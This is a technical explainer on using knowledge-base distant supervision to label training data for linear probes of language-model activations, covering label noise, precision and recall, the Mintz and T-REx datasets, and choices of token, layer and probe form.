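# Distant supervision as a source of labels for probing model activations for facts

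## What are distant supervision and activation probes?

Distant supervision is a way of labelling text without human annotators. A program finds a sentence that mentions two entities and labels it with the relation that a database of facts lists between them. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers a language model computes while processing text. Researchers use it to test whether those numbers contain particular information, such as whether a sentence gives a person's birthplace. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and distant supervision can supply them in bulk. Some of the labels will be wrong, and training treats them the same as correct ones.

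### Facts as triples

An entity is a particular thing with a name: a person, a town, a company, a film. A relation is a type of link between entities, such as place of birth. A triple puts a subject entity, a relation and an object entity in a fixed order and so records one fact:

(Edwin Hubble, place of birth, Marshfield)

A knowledge base is a database of triples such as (Hubble, born in, Marshfield), which records that the American astronomer Edwin Hubble was born in Marshfield, Missouri. The order matters because the first entity is the subject of the relation and the last is its object. *Distant Supervision from Knowledge Graphs*, an encyclopedia entry by Smirnova, Audiffren and Cudré-Mauroux, describes a knowledge base as a graph in which every entity is a node and every triple is a labelled arrow from subject to object, which is why many papers call it a knowledge graph. The nodes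 stand for entities, not their names. For example, William Tell has the identifier Q30908 in Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, and a program that finds the words "William Tell" in a text still has to work out whether they refer to that entry or to Rossini's opera.

Much of this data came from Wikipedia's infoboxes, the summary tables beside many articles. DBpedia, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia, has over 2 billion triples, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Freebase, now part of Wikidata, held 116 million facts about 9 million entities in 2008, according to *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009).

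The sentence "Astronomer Edwin Hubble was born in Marshfield, Missouri" mentions both entities of the triple above, so distant supervision labels it "place of birth" without anyone having to read it. Any other sentence that mentions Hubble and Marshfield gets the same label. Smirnova and colleagues use the usual term, "bag", for the set of all sentences that share an entity pair.

### Tokens, layers and activations

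A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as standard for large language models. A transformer processes tokens through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that every layer adds to. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) call this vector the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads can move information from one token's stream to another's, and another part of the layer processes each token separately.

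An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. A ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model therefore yields 320 activations, and whoever trains a probe has to choose which to use. Most work on whole statements uses the last token, because these models process text from left to right and only the last token's activation can draw on the entire statement. Researchers choose the layer by trial. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which tests probes that separate true statements from false ones, accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset. Some researchers probe parts of a layer instead. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the outputs of single attention heads, each a vector of 128 numbers. They trained a trial probe on each head, of which there are 1,024 in the version of Llama 2 they mainly studied, and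 kept the few heads whose probes did best.

### The probe

The model stays frozen while the probe trains, meaning that its own weights do not change. The probe can therefore use only what the activation already contains. Call the activation h, and let the label y be 1 if the example has the property of interest and 0 if it lacks it. The commonest probe is a logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

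Here w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and the bias b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function σ then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. In Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, which classifies film reviews, the total is 0.833 and the sigmoid turns it into 0.70. The classifier answers yes because 0.70 is above 0.5. The inputs in that example are features that a person devised, such as the number of favourable words in the review. A probe does the same arithmetic on the model's own numbers, whose meaning nobody knows in advance.

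Training searches for the w and b that make the correct labels probable. For each example the probe pays a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is small when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the opposite label. A mislabeled example therefore has the most influence on a probe that would otherwise have classified it correctly.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical way to train a probe. The examples are statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probe's input is the activation of the final token at one layer. It is trained for 1,000 steps on 70% of the statements and tested on the other 30%.

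Activation probing came from image recognition. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image classifiers, and Azaria and Mitchell later trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes could fail on inputs as simple as a negated sentence. Marks and Tegmark concluded that such probes may have found "other features that correlate with truth on their training data".

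A simpler probe needs no training at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

The difference-in-means probe, also called mass-mean or diffMean, uses a vector w that points from the average activation of the negative examples to that of the positive ones. The score of a new activation h is w · h, and the probe needs a cut-off to turn that score into a label. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets the cut-off halfway between the scores of the two averages, so the probe gives each new activation the label of the closer average.

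Both probes draw a flat boundary through the space of activations, but the angle of the boundary can differ. Suppose one number in h is slightly higher on average for positive examples but also varies widely within each class, perhaps because it depends on sentence length. Difference-in-means gives that number a weight equal to the gap between the averages, however noisy the number is, while logistic regression can learn to give it less weight. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that logistic regression can separate the classes better when the direction between their averages is not the best one for separating them.

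In practice the gap is often small. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, logistic regression was among the most accurate probes and difference-in-means did reasonably well. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, did worse than logistic regression. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that Marks and Tegmark found difference-in-means did worse than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and about as well on the larger versions.

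### Why labels are the bottleneck

A probe has one weight for every number in the activation, so it can fit a small training set even when there is no pattern to learn. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any d + 1 points into any two groups. A probe on a single attention head of 128 numbers can therefore fit 129 examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Success on the training examples proves little unless there are many more than d + 1 of them, or the probe also succeeds on examples it has not seen, which need labels too.

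The number of labels a probe needs depends on its use. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), which uses activations to choose between candidate answers, needed only fifty examples, and its difference-in-means direction came within 2.1 percentage points of a logistic regression trained on the same number. Liu and colleagues saw no significant gain beyond 800 training examples per dataset, but adding more datasets did help. A logistic regression probe that they trained only on TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions for measuring truthfulness, scored 82% on held-out questions from that set but averaged 54% across eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task that the probe had not met in training. Covering many relations, entities and phrasings therefore matters more than having many examples of one kind,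 and such a varied set is expensive to label by hand.

Nooralahzadeh (2020) notes in *Low-Resource Adaptation of Neural NLP Models* that annotating text for each new variety of language requires experts and is usually expensive. TACRED, one of the larger hand-labelled collections, has 106,264 examples for 41 relations, but Jurafsky and Martin report that annotators marked about 80% of them as showing no relation. That leaves about 500 positive examples per relation on average. Freebase listed 105,799 birthplaces in 2008, nearly as many entries for one relation as TACRED has examples in total, and each entry can match several sentences.

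### Three ways to get labels from a database

A database can supply labels in three ways, and only the first, matching natural sentences, is distant supervision in the strict sense. In matching, a program finds existing sentences that mention both Hubble and Marshfield and labels them with the relation between the two. In writing statements, a template turns the Hubble triple into "Edwin Hubble was born in Marshfield", which is labeled true, and swapping in another town, such as Ulm, gives a statement labeled false. Here the template guarantees that the sentence expresses the relation. In grading, a researcher asks the model where Hubble was born and uses the database to label its answer right or wrong. The same triple can therefore produce three datasets with different kinds of label, and a probe learns something different from each.

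### Wrong labels, precision and recall

A false positive label is a positive label on an example that lacks the property the probe is meant to read. For example, GIDS, a distantly supervised dataset available on Hugging Face, contains a passage about Thomas Passmore, "then the County Grand Master of the Orange Order in Belfast". Its label is place of birth, but the passage doesn't mention where he was born. The same label is correct for another GIDS passage, which begins "James_Robert_Rhind was born in Inverness". The Passmore label is wrong if the probe is meant to read what the sentence states, but it could be right if the probe is meant to read where he was born, since he may well have been born in Belfast.

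A false negative label is a negative label on an example that has the property. Smirnova and colleagues attribute most of these to gaps in the database. The two entities are related in reality, but the triple is missing, so the program labels the sentence "no relation". Linking a name to the wrong entity can also cause a false negative. In another GIDS passage on Hugging Face, a baseball player called Bob attended Duke University. The dataset links "Bob" to an entity named "Alice_and_Bob", which has no listed relation to Duke, so the label is negative.

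Two standard measures keep these errors apart. Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real positives that received a positive label. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, the lecture slides of Hockenmaier, in *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, give them as:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

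Suppose that 100 sentences out of 1,000 state a birthplace. A database match labels 120 sentences positive, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 60/120, or 50%, and recall is 60/100, or 60%. Accuracy is 90%, but a program that labelled every sentence negative would also reach 90% without finding any birthplaces. Slides from Wellesley College give a more extreme example, a classifier for passages about smell that is 99.99% accurate but never finds one.

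The same two measures apply to the probe itself, and bad labels also distort these scores. A perfect probe would pick out exactly the 100 sentences that state a birthplace. Scored against the database labels in the example, it would have a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%, because 40 of its correct answers would count as mistakes and 60 sentences that state no birthplace would count as misses. Showing that the probe was right requires a test set whose labels people have checked independently of the database match.

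## How does a database label sentences?

Matching a database to text takes several steps. For a Stanford course, MacCartney and Potts (2021) built a version small enough to show what each step does. It uses 331,696 passages of web text and 45,884 Freebase triples covering 16 relations.

### The labelling algorithm

The program first finds names using a named entity tagger, which marks each word as part of the name of a person, a location, an organisation or something else, or as not part of a name. Mintz and colleagues then joined neighbouring words with the same tag, so that "Edwin" and "Hubble" became a single mention. This method misses sentences that use a pronoun for one of the entities. Smirnova and colleagues give the example of a sentence that describes Elon Musk as a co-founder of Tesla Motors but calls him only "he". To find such sentences, the program needs coreference resolution,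 which works out which words in a text refer to the same thing.

The next step is to link each mention to an entry in the database. MacCartney and Potts did not have to do this, because their passages came from a Google dataset that already ties each mention to a Wikipedia article. In ordinary text, the program has to choose the entry, and a wrong choice can lead to a wrong label, as it did for the baseball player Bob.

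The program then looks up each pair in both orders, since most relations run in one direction. In MacCartney and Potts's database, Tesla Motors has the relation "founders" to Musk, and Musk has the relation "worked at" to Tesla Motors. A pair can also have several relations in the same order. Ptolemy XIII is listed as both the brother and the husband of Cleopatra, and 143 people have the same place listed as their place of birth and place of death.

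Every relation that the lookup returns becomes a label. Let E(s) be the set of entities that sentence s mentions, and let K be the set of triples (e₁, r, e₂) in the database. The labelled data are then

A = {(s, e₁, r, e₂) : e₁ ∈ E(s), e₂ ∈ E(s), (e₁, r, e₂) ∈ K}

This definition doesn't depend on the words around the two names. Surdeanu, Tibshirani and colleagues (2012) point out in *Multi-instance multi-label learning for relation extraction* that a sentence with Balzac and France might express his birth there, his death there, a relation nobody has listed, or no relation. The program attaches the same labels in all four cases.

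A database supplies only positive labels, so the negatives usually come from pairs of entities that occur together in the text but in no triple. MacCartney and Potts found 247,405 such pairs, more than five times the number of triples, so they recommend training on only a sample. The pairs include the Beatles and Keith Moon, a correct negative, since Moon was the drummer of the Who. They also include *Inglourious Basterds* and Christoph Waltz, who acted in that film. Film performances are one of the 16 relations, so the triple is missing from the database, and a sentence about his role would get a false negative label.

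Finally, the program groups the sentences into bags, one for each entity pair. Bag size depends heavily on the relation. In MacCartney and Potts's data, a pair of neighbouring countries or regions has about 35 passages on average, but a person and their birthplace have only 1.5. A birthplace label therefore often depends on a single sentence, and if that sentence doesn't say where the person was born, the bag has no other sentence that does.

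### Where the method came from

Smirnova and colleagues credit Mintz and colleagues with first proposing, in 2009, that a knowledge base could supply training labels. Mintz and colleagues pointed to earlier work in bioinformatics by Craven and Kumlien, who tried in 1999 to extract facts from the text of biomedical records and used "weakly" labelled examples to reduce the effort of training.

*Learning Syntactic Patterns for Automatic Hypernym Discovery*, by Snow, Jurafsky and Ng, is a closer precursor to distant supervision. It aimed to build a program that finds pairs of nouns, such as "Shakespeare" and "author", where the first is an instance or a kind of the second. Earlier programs had relied on a handful of hand-written patterns, like the one in "such authors as Herrick and Shakespeare". Snow and colleagues took their text from over 6 million sentences of news and their labels from WordNet,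 a database that arranges nouns from the general to the specific. Using WordNet, they labelled 752,311 pairs of nouns, 14,387 of them as positive.

Each noun in a positive pair had to have only one common meaning, which avoided most of the linking problem. Both nouns in a negative pair had to be in WordNet, with neither above the other in the hierarchy, so a noun missing from WordNet never produced a negative label.

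For each pair of nouns, Snow and colleagues counted how often each of 69,592 grammatical patterns connected the two, and they trained a logistic regression on these counts and the automatic labels. They compared the classifier with the patterns experts had written by hand, using the F-score, which combines precision and recall into one number. Tested on WordNet's own labels, the classifier averaged 0.348 and the hand-written patterns 0.150.

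### The Freebase experiment of 2009

Mintz and colleagues kept this design but replaced WordNet's single relation with many from Freebase. They started with 7,300 relations, merged those that were the reverse of each other, removed entities of little interest such as user profiles, and kept the 102 largest relations. That left 1.8 million triples about 940,000 entities.

The text came from Wikipedia, with 800,000 articles for training and another 400,000 for testing. Wikipedia suits the method unusually well because its sentences state facts that news reports tend to omit, and because a fact that Freebase took from an infobox has a good chance of appearing in a Wikipedia sentence too. Other kinds of text would probably yield fewer correct matches.

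The classifier used patterns in the sentence. For "Astronomer Edwin Hubble was born in Marshfield, Missouri", one pattern is a person's name, then "was born in", then the name of a location. Longer versions add a word or two from either side, such as "Astronomer". Other patterns record the grammatical path between the names, which helps when many words separate them, as when a sentence names a film, then its studio, then its director. A sentence matches a pattern only if every part matches exactly.

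Mintz and colleagues illustrate good and bad matches with two Freebase entries, which record that Virginia contains Richmond and that France contains Nantes. The program labels both the phrase "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" and the sentence "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France" as "location-contains". The Richmond phrase is useful because the same pattern occurs in "Vienna, the capital of Austria", which gives the classifier evidence that Austria contains Vienna. The Nantes sentence is about a royal decree and gives no information about where Nantes is.

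The Nantes error does little harm here, because "helped the Protestants of" will rarely connect two other places. Recurring errors do more harm. In MacCartney and Potts's data, the 143 people whose birthplace is also their place of death account for about 13% of birthplace triples. Distant supervision labels every "died in" sentence about one of these people and that place as "place of birth", so the classifier is trained repeatedly on the same wrong pattern. An activation probe is more exposed even to one-off errors, because it has no separate weight for each rare pattern. The Nantes sentence therefore adjusts the same weights as every other example.

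#### Pooling, training and negatives

Mintz and colleagues pooled the patterns from all the sentences in a bag. If a pair occurs in ten sentences and each supplies three patterns, the pair has 30. Pooling can settle cases that no single sentence can. "Steven Spielberg's film Saving Private Ryan" would also fit if Spielberg were the film's writer or producer. "Saving Private Ryan, directed by Steven Spielberg" doesn't show that *Saving Private Ryan* is a film, since people also direct organisations, as in "Robert Mueller directed the FBI". Together, the two phrases suggest a film and its director.

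The classifier was a multiclass logistic regression, which extends the two-way version to any number of labels. With x for the pooled patterns of a pair, the probability of relation r is

p(r | x) = exp(w_r · x + b_r) / Σₖ exp(w_k · x + b_k)

Each relation has its own weights w and bias b, and the denominator sums over all the relations, so the probabilities add up to 1. With only two labels, the formula reduces to the sigmoid. The classifier assigned each pair the most probable relation, and Mintz and colleagues ranked the results by confidence. Since each pair got only one relation, the classifier could not label Musk as both a founder and an employee of Tesla.

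For the label "unrelated", Mintz and colleagues trained the classifier on a random 1% of the pairs that Freebase did not list. They expected the pairs in this sample that were actually related to have little effect. In the test articles, 98.7% of pairs had none of the 102 relations. If the training articles were similar, a 1% sample would leave about three unrelated pairs for every four related ones, whereas real text has about 76 unrelated pairs for every related one. A classifier trained on such a mixture tends to predict relations too often, which is one reason to trust only its most confident predictions.

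#### Results

Mintz and colleagues checked the classifier's predictions automatically and with human judges. For the automatic check, they trained on half of the Freebase triples and looked for the predictions in the other half. This takes little effort, but it counts a true prediction as an error whenever Freebase lacks the fact. For the human check, they trained on all the triples and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge whether predictions not yet in Freebase were true.

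The main reported precision is 67.6% for 10,000 extracted facts. Human workers checked only the ten relations that the classifier predicted most often, out of the 102 mentioned in the abstract. For each of the ten, they judged a sample of 100 from the 1,000 most confident predictions. The average precision was 0.67 when the classifier used both word patterns and grammatical paths.

Precision varied widely around that average. It was 0.91 for place of birth and 0.84 for location-contains, but 0.46 for film director and 0.42 for the seat of a US county. With samples of 100, each figure has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the difference between the two lowest could easily be chance, but the gap between place of birth and film director is far too large for that. Mintz and colleagues describe the film relations as particularly ambiguous, since much of what people write about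 a film and its director would also fit its writer or producer.

These figures measure the precision of the extracted facts, not the share of training sentences with correct labels. The workers judged whether the relation held in reality, and a classifier that pools many sentences can reach a true conclusion even if some of them have the wrong label. The 67.6% is therefore not an estimate of label quality for a probe trained on individual sentences.

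The predictions were also skewed towards a few relations. Among the 100,000 most confident predictions in the automatic check, 60% were location-contains, 13% were place of birth and 10% were nationality, although location-contains made up only about 14% of the input Freebase triples. Matching may cause part of this skew, because people often mention places together. In MacCartney and Potts's data, "contains" and "adjoins" account for 44% of the triples but 64% of the labels after matching. If a probe were trained on all the matches without balancing the relations, most of its training examples would be about geography.

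### T-REx

Mintz and colleagues built their labels to train one system. In *T-REx*, Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018) did similar matching on a larger scale and published the labelled text for others to use. From 4.6 million abstracts (the opening text of English Wikipedia articles) and 144 million Wikidata triples, they obtained 11 million matches between a triple and a sentence, spread over 3.09 million abstracts and more than 600 relations. An earlier dataset that matched New York Times articles with Freebase had 39,000 matches, 30.7% of them for a single relation.

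DBpedia Spotlight linked the names in each abstract to database entries. Another tool picked out dates, so that the match could include facts such as dates of birth. Coreference resolution linked pronouns to the names they refer to. Elsahar and colleagues then used three methods, called aligners, to decide which triples belong to which sentence.

| Aligner | Condition for attaching a triple to a sentence | Matches | Relations | Judged correct |
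|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllEnt | The sentence mentions both entities, by name or by pronoun | 11.1 million | 633 | 88% |
| SPO | The sentence names both entities and contains a name for the relation | 1.2 million | 336 | 95.7% |
| NoSub | The sentence names one entity, and the other is the subject of the article | 5.2 million | 642 | 97.8% |

AllEnt is closest to the basic algorithm. Elsahar and colleagues show its weakness with a short passage on David Bowie, which gives his birthplace as Brixton, London, and names his mother and father. Because AllEnt considers every pair of entities, it also attaches triples about his parents' divorce and his mother's death in London, neither of which the passage mentions. SPO rejects both triples because the passage has no words for divorce or death, and NoSub rejects them because neither involves Bowie.

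NoSub assumes that most sentences in an encyclopedia article are about the article's subject, even when they do not repeat the name. This assumption suits Wikipedia but would be much riskier for a news report about several people. NoSub also does not record where the subject appears in the sentence, while SPO records the positions of both entities and of the words for the relation. A probe that reads the activation at an entity's name needs the name's position to select the right token.

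#### How Elsahar and colleagues measured the 97.8%

Elsahar and colleagues checked 2,600 of the matches, from 700 abstracts, by giving each to at least five online workers. Workers were told to mark a triple as correct only if the document explicitly mentioned it. One question in four was a test with a known answer, and anyone who scored below 80% on the tests was disqualified. A majority vote decided whether each match was correct. On average, 96% of the workers agreed with the majority about NoSub's matches and 85% about AllEnt's.

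The resulting "accuracy" is the share of attached triples that the workers accepted, which makes it a measure of precision, not of recall.

The 97.8% also applies only to NoSub. The full set of 11.1 million matches comes from AllEnt, and if its 88% accuracy holds throughout, about 1.3 million are wrong. The errors are concentrated in certain relations. AllEnt was right every time for dates of birth, but only 40% of the time for capitals and 14% for shared borders, presumably because a sentence can name two neighbouring countries without mentioning their border. SPO scored 100% on capitals and borders. Elsahar and colleagues do not report how many matches they checked for each relation, so these percentages are rough.

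The 97.8% is also limited because the workers judged whether the document mentioned the fact, while the dataset attaches the fact to a particular sentence. In the sample record on the *T-REx* project page, NoSub has attached the triple (Andorra, official language, Catalan) to the first sentence of the article on Andorra, where "Catalan" only introduces the country's name in Catalan. The article mentions the official language several sentences later, so a worker who followed the instructions would accept the triple. A probe trained to read the expressed relation from the first sentence would get a false positive label.

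## How do these labels train a probe, and what can the probe read?

Distant supervision produces sentences, each with two marked names and a relation label. To turn them into training data for a probe, a researcher runs each sentence through the frozen model and saves the activations at chosen tokens. *Fine-tuning Pre-Trained Transformer Language Models to Distantly Supervised Relation Extraction* (2019) instead trained the language model itself on such labels. Fine-tuning can produce a good classifier, but the classifier's success is poor evidence about what the original activations contained.

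### Choosing the tokens

A name often takes up several tokens ("Marshfield" might be split into "Marsh" and "field"), but the probe needs one vector for the whole name. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) uses the vector at the name's last token, since it can include information from the earlier ones. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), which studies relations between common nouns such as "robin" and "bird", averages the token vectors instead.

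For probes of whole statements, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) considered using the usual last token, the average over all tokens, or every token as a separate example, and chose the average. But it had already used the average to shortlist five layers, which may have favoured that option.

### Combining two vectors

A relation holds between two entities, so a probe for relations often needs an activation for each. Let s be the activation at the subject and o the activation at the object, each with d numbers. There are three simple ways to combine them:

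- concatenation, [s ; o], which puts one vector after the other and has 2d numbers
- difference, o − s, which has d numbers
- elementwise product, s ⊙ o, which multiplies the first number of s by the first of o, and so on, and has d numbers

Runge and Hovy (2020), in *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, gave a logistic regression all three at once. One kind of entity vector they used came from BERT, an early transformer, and had 768 numbers, so the input for each pair had 3,072. They trained a separate two-way probe for each of 244 relations, which also allows a pair to have more than one relation.

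Concatenation alone has a weakness. A linear probe on [s ; o] computes

w₁ · s + w₂ · o + b

which adds a score for the subject to a score for the object. Suppose the model encodes each name separately, and the probe should accept Hubble with Marshfield and Einstein with Ulm but reject the swapped pairs. The two correct pairs have the same total score as the two swapped pairs, because both totals contain the same four entity scores. The probe therefore can't put both correct pairs above its cut-off and both swapped pairs below it. Using the difference doesn't help, since it is also a sum of one term for each entity. The difference is useful if a relation amounts to a constant shift, so that o − s is about the same for every person and their birthplace. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) tests for this pattern with what it calls a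 translational probe.

The elementwise product avoids the problem because its score depends on how the two vectors match. But it is the same in either order, so it can't distinguish "contains" from "is contained in" without help from one of the other two. A bilinear probe handles both matching and order:

score for relation r = sᵀ W_r o

Here W_r is a d × d table of weights, one for each pairing of a number in s with a number in o. Cao and colleagues chose this form partly because concatenation creates a new space of pairs, and they wanted to study the space the model itself uses. But with d = 4,096, a bilinear probe has 16.8 million weights per relation, compared with 8,192 for concatenation, and few relations have enough labelled sentences to determine that many.

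In natural sentences the weakness of concatenation matters less, because attention has already mixed information about the two entities. In "Hubble was born in Marshfield", the activation at "Marshfield" can also contain information about Hubble. Cao and colleagues treated such mixing as a possible shortcut and removed every pair of words that came from the same sentence. That precaution is impossible with distant supervision, since all of its examples are pairs from the same sentence.

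### Fitting the probe

Let x be the combined vector for one example, with M numbers, and let there be N examples and C classes. The inputs form an N × M table. The probe has a C × M table of weights and one bias per class, and the softmax formula that Mintz and colleagues used for their classifier turns its scores into probabilities. Training minimises the average cross-entropy, often with a penalty on large weights:

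loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

where yᵢ is the database's label for example i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 10,000 sentences, concatenated activations of 4,096 numbers each, and 16 relations plus a "no relation" class, the input table is 10,000 × 8,192 and the probe has 139,264 weights.

The "no relation" class is easy to leave out. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to choose among relations and note that their method doesn't detect whether a sentence expresses a relation at all. A probe like theirs must assign a relation to every sentence, even if the sentence expresses none.

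Popovič and Färber also found that the probe worked better with the contributions of individual attention heads as input than with the attention state as a whole. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy was 91.1% against 86.8% when the probe chose among five relations after training on five examples of each. They used only those training examples to select up to 3,000 numbers per relation as inputs. The probe therefore had far more weights than examples, but it still did well on new sentences.

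### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually train one probe per layer and compare the probes on a development set, separate from the training and test examples. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models hold facts that they fail to express, used about 2,000 questions for training, 200 for development and 1,700 for testing. Each entity should appear in only one set, or the probe may succeed by memorising it.

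The development set matters because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose probes on all 32 layers had a true accuracy of 80%. On 200 examples, each measured score would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the highest of 32 independent scores would average about 86%. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, but only a fresh test set removes it.

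The best layer to probe varies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* chose layer 33 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) looked for stored facts in the activation at the subject's name and found the best layers roughly 50% to 80% of the way through the models they tested. When they repeated the work with facts from T-REx, accuracy peaked about 75% of the way through all three models.

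Choosing a layer by its accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind can still lead to a bad choice. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. On a development set without negated statements, those layers would have looked as good as later ones that handled negation correctly.

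### Three things a label could mean

The same method can train probes for three targets: the relation the sentence expresses between the two entities, the fact the model stored during training (whether or not the sentence states it), and the truth value of the statement.

Distant supervision would label the invented sentence "Hubble returned to Marshfield" as "place of birth", because the database lists Marshfield as Hubble's birthplace. The label is wrong for the relation the sentence expresses, since people return to many places where they weren't born. If the model has learned where Hubble was born, though, the label is right for the fact it has stored. The label doesn't show whether the sentence is true, because a birthplace entry doesn't record whether he ever went back.

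Small changes to the sentence, also invented, alter the answers but not the label:

| Sentence | Database label | Right for the expressed relation? | Right for the stored fact? | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble was born in Marshfield | place of birth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hubble returned to Marshfield | place of birth | No | Yes | The triple can't settle it |
| Hubble was not born in Marshfield | place of birth | No, the sentence denies it | Yes | No |

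Mintz and colleagues, quoted by Nooralahzadeh, assumed only that "any sentence that contains those two entities might express that relation". "Might" is accurate, but a probe's loss function treats every label as correct unless the researcher adjusts for doubtful ones.

The "Yes" answers for the stored fact also depend on the model. A triple records what the database contains, and a small model may never have learned where Hubble was born. In their T-REx experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues kept a fact only if the first token of the correct answer was among the model's three most likely predictions. This filter makes the labels better suited to stored facts, but it also removes harder facts, so the accuracy doesn't apply to the database as a whole.

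### How position limits what a probe can read

In a left-to-right model, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. "Hubble was born in Marshfield" and "Hubble returned to Marshfield" therefore have the same activation at "Hubble" if nothing comes before them. A probe on that token can't distinguish the two sentences, however good its labels are. It can only use information the model associates with Hubble, so this position is suitable for testing stored facts.

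#### Before the object

A relation label is a poor target at the subject's name. Hubble has a birthplace, a nationality and an occupation, so the same activation would have to carry several labels depending on the sentence. Ravfogel and colleagues made the object the target instead. For each relation r they trained a linear map from the subject's activation to a vector for the object:

ô = W_r s + b_r, with loss = 1 − cos(ô, u)

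Here u is the vector the model uses to score the first token of the correct answer as its next word. When ô and u point the same way, their cosine is 1 and the loss is zero. To test the map, Ravfogel and colleagues compared ô with the corresponding vector for every token in the model's vocabulary and checked whether u ranked first. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar map from landmarks to countries, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France.

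A probe can also read the activation at the token just before the object. In "Hubble was born in Marshfield", the activation at "in" can combine Hubble with the words "born in", and the model is about to predict a place. A probe that predicts the town from this activation tests the stored fact, as long as the town doesn't appear earlier in the passage. If it does, the probe could pick up a copy of it from the text. A probe that predicts the relation could just be reading "born in", so it tests the expressed relation.

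Natural sentences may express a relation indirectly or identify it only after naming the object. For example, one sentence Popovič and Färber use describes a woman as the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and the mother of Tiger Shroff, but the relation they want is between Jackie and his child Tiger. They therefore showed the model each sentence with both names blanked out, then had it write the sentence in full, and took the activation just before the object. By then the model had processed all the surrounding words but not the object's name. Where the object came before the subject, they blanked out only the object, since otherwise the model would have been recalling the subject.

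A simpler solution is to discard sentences that mention the object before the subject. *ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025) filtered T-REx this way to add database knowledge to a language model, not to train a probe. The resulting dataset, *T-REx Bite*, has about 6.4 million training passages of at most 512 characters, and no subject appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. These properties would also suit a probe for stored facts.

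Earlier text can override a model's stored knowledge even at tokens before the object. Tighidet and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", and then asked them to complete another sentence about his citizenship. The models mostly repeated the false statement. Probes trained to predict whether a model would follow the text or its stored knowledge were most accurate, at up to 87%, on the words for the relation in the second sentence. At the first token of the prompt, before the false statement, they did no better than guessing. A passage is therefore a poor test of stored knowledge if it states or contradicts the fact before the probed token.

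#### At the object and after

Activations at the object and later tokens also carry the object's identity. A probe for the expressed relation usually has to read one of these tokens, because a sentence has to mention both entities before it can relate them. But the probe can then rely on the object's name instead of the relation. If most sentences that mention small towns have the label "place of birth", a probe can label most of those sentences correctly just by recognising a small town. Cao and colleagues tested how much their probes relied on a word's identity by using the activation of the token before it, which in a left-to-right model depends only on the context before the word.

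That method doesn't work for BERT and similar models, which process text in both directions. In these models, the activation at "Hubble" can already depend on "Marshfield", so the researcher has to hide the object before running the model. Cao and colleagues replaced the object with a mask, a special token that stands for a missing word.

A simple statement also needs its object to be true or false, since "Hubble was born in" is neither. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) trained small transformers in which a signal at the object's token separated true statements from false ones. In a three-layer version, the second layer copied this signal to a later token.

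### Why truthfulness needs another step

Even when the probe reads the right token, distant supervision alone can't train it to detect truthfulness, because it doesn't supply false statements. Its positive examples are sentences about listed pairs, mostly from sources such as Wikipedia whose writers try to be accurate. Its negative examples are sentences about unlisted pairs, and these are usually just as true. "Hubble studied in Chicago" would be a negative example if the database listed no relation between Hubble and Chicago, although he did study there. A probe trained on these labels would learn to separate some kinds of true statement from others.

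Labelling every sentence "true" wouldn't train a useful probe. If y = 1 for every example, the cross-entropy loss reduces to −log σ(w · h + b), which approaches zero as b grows, even when every weight in w is zero. The probe would then classify every statement as true without using the activation. A difference-in-means probe couldn't be computed, because there would be no negative examples to average.

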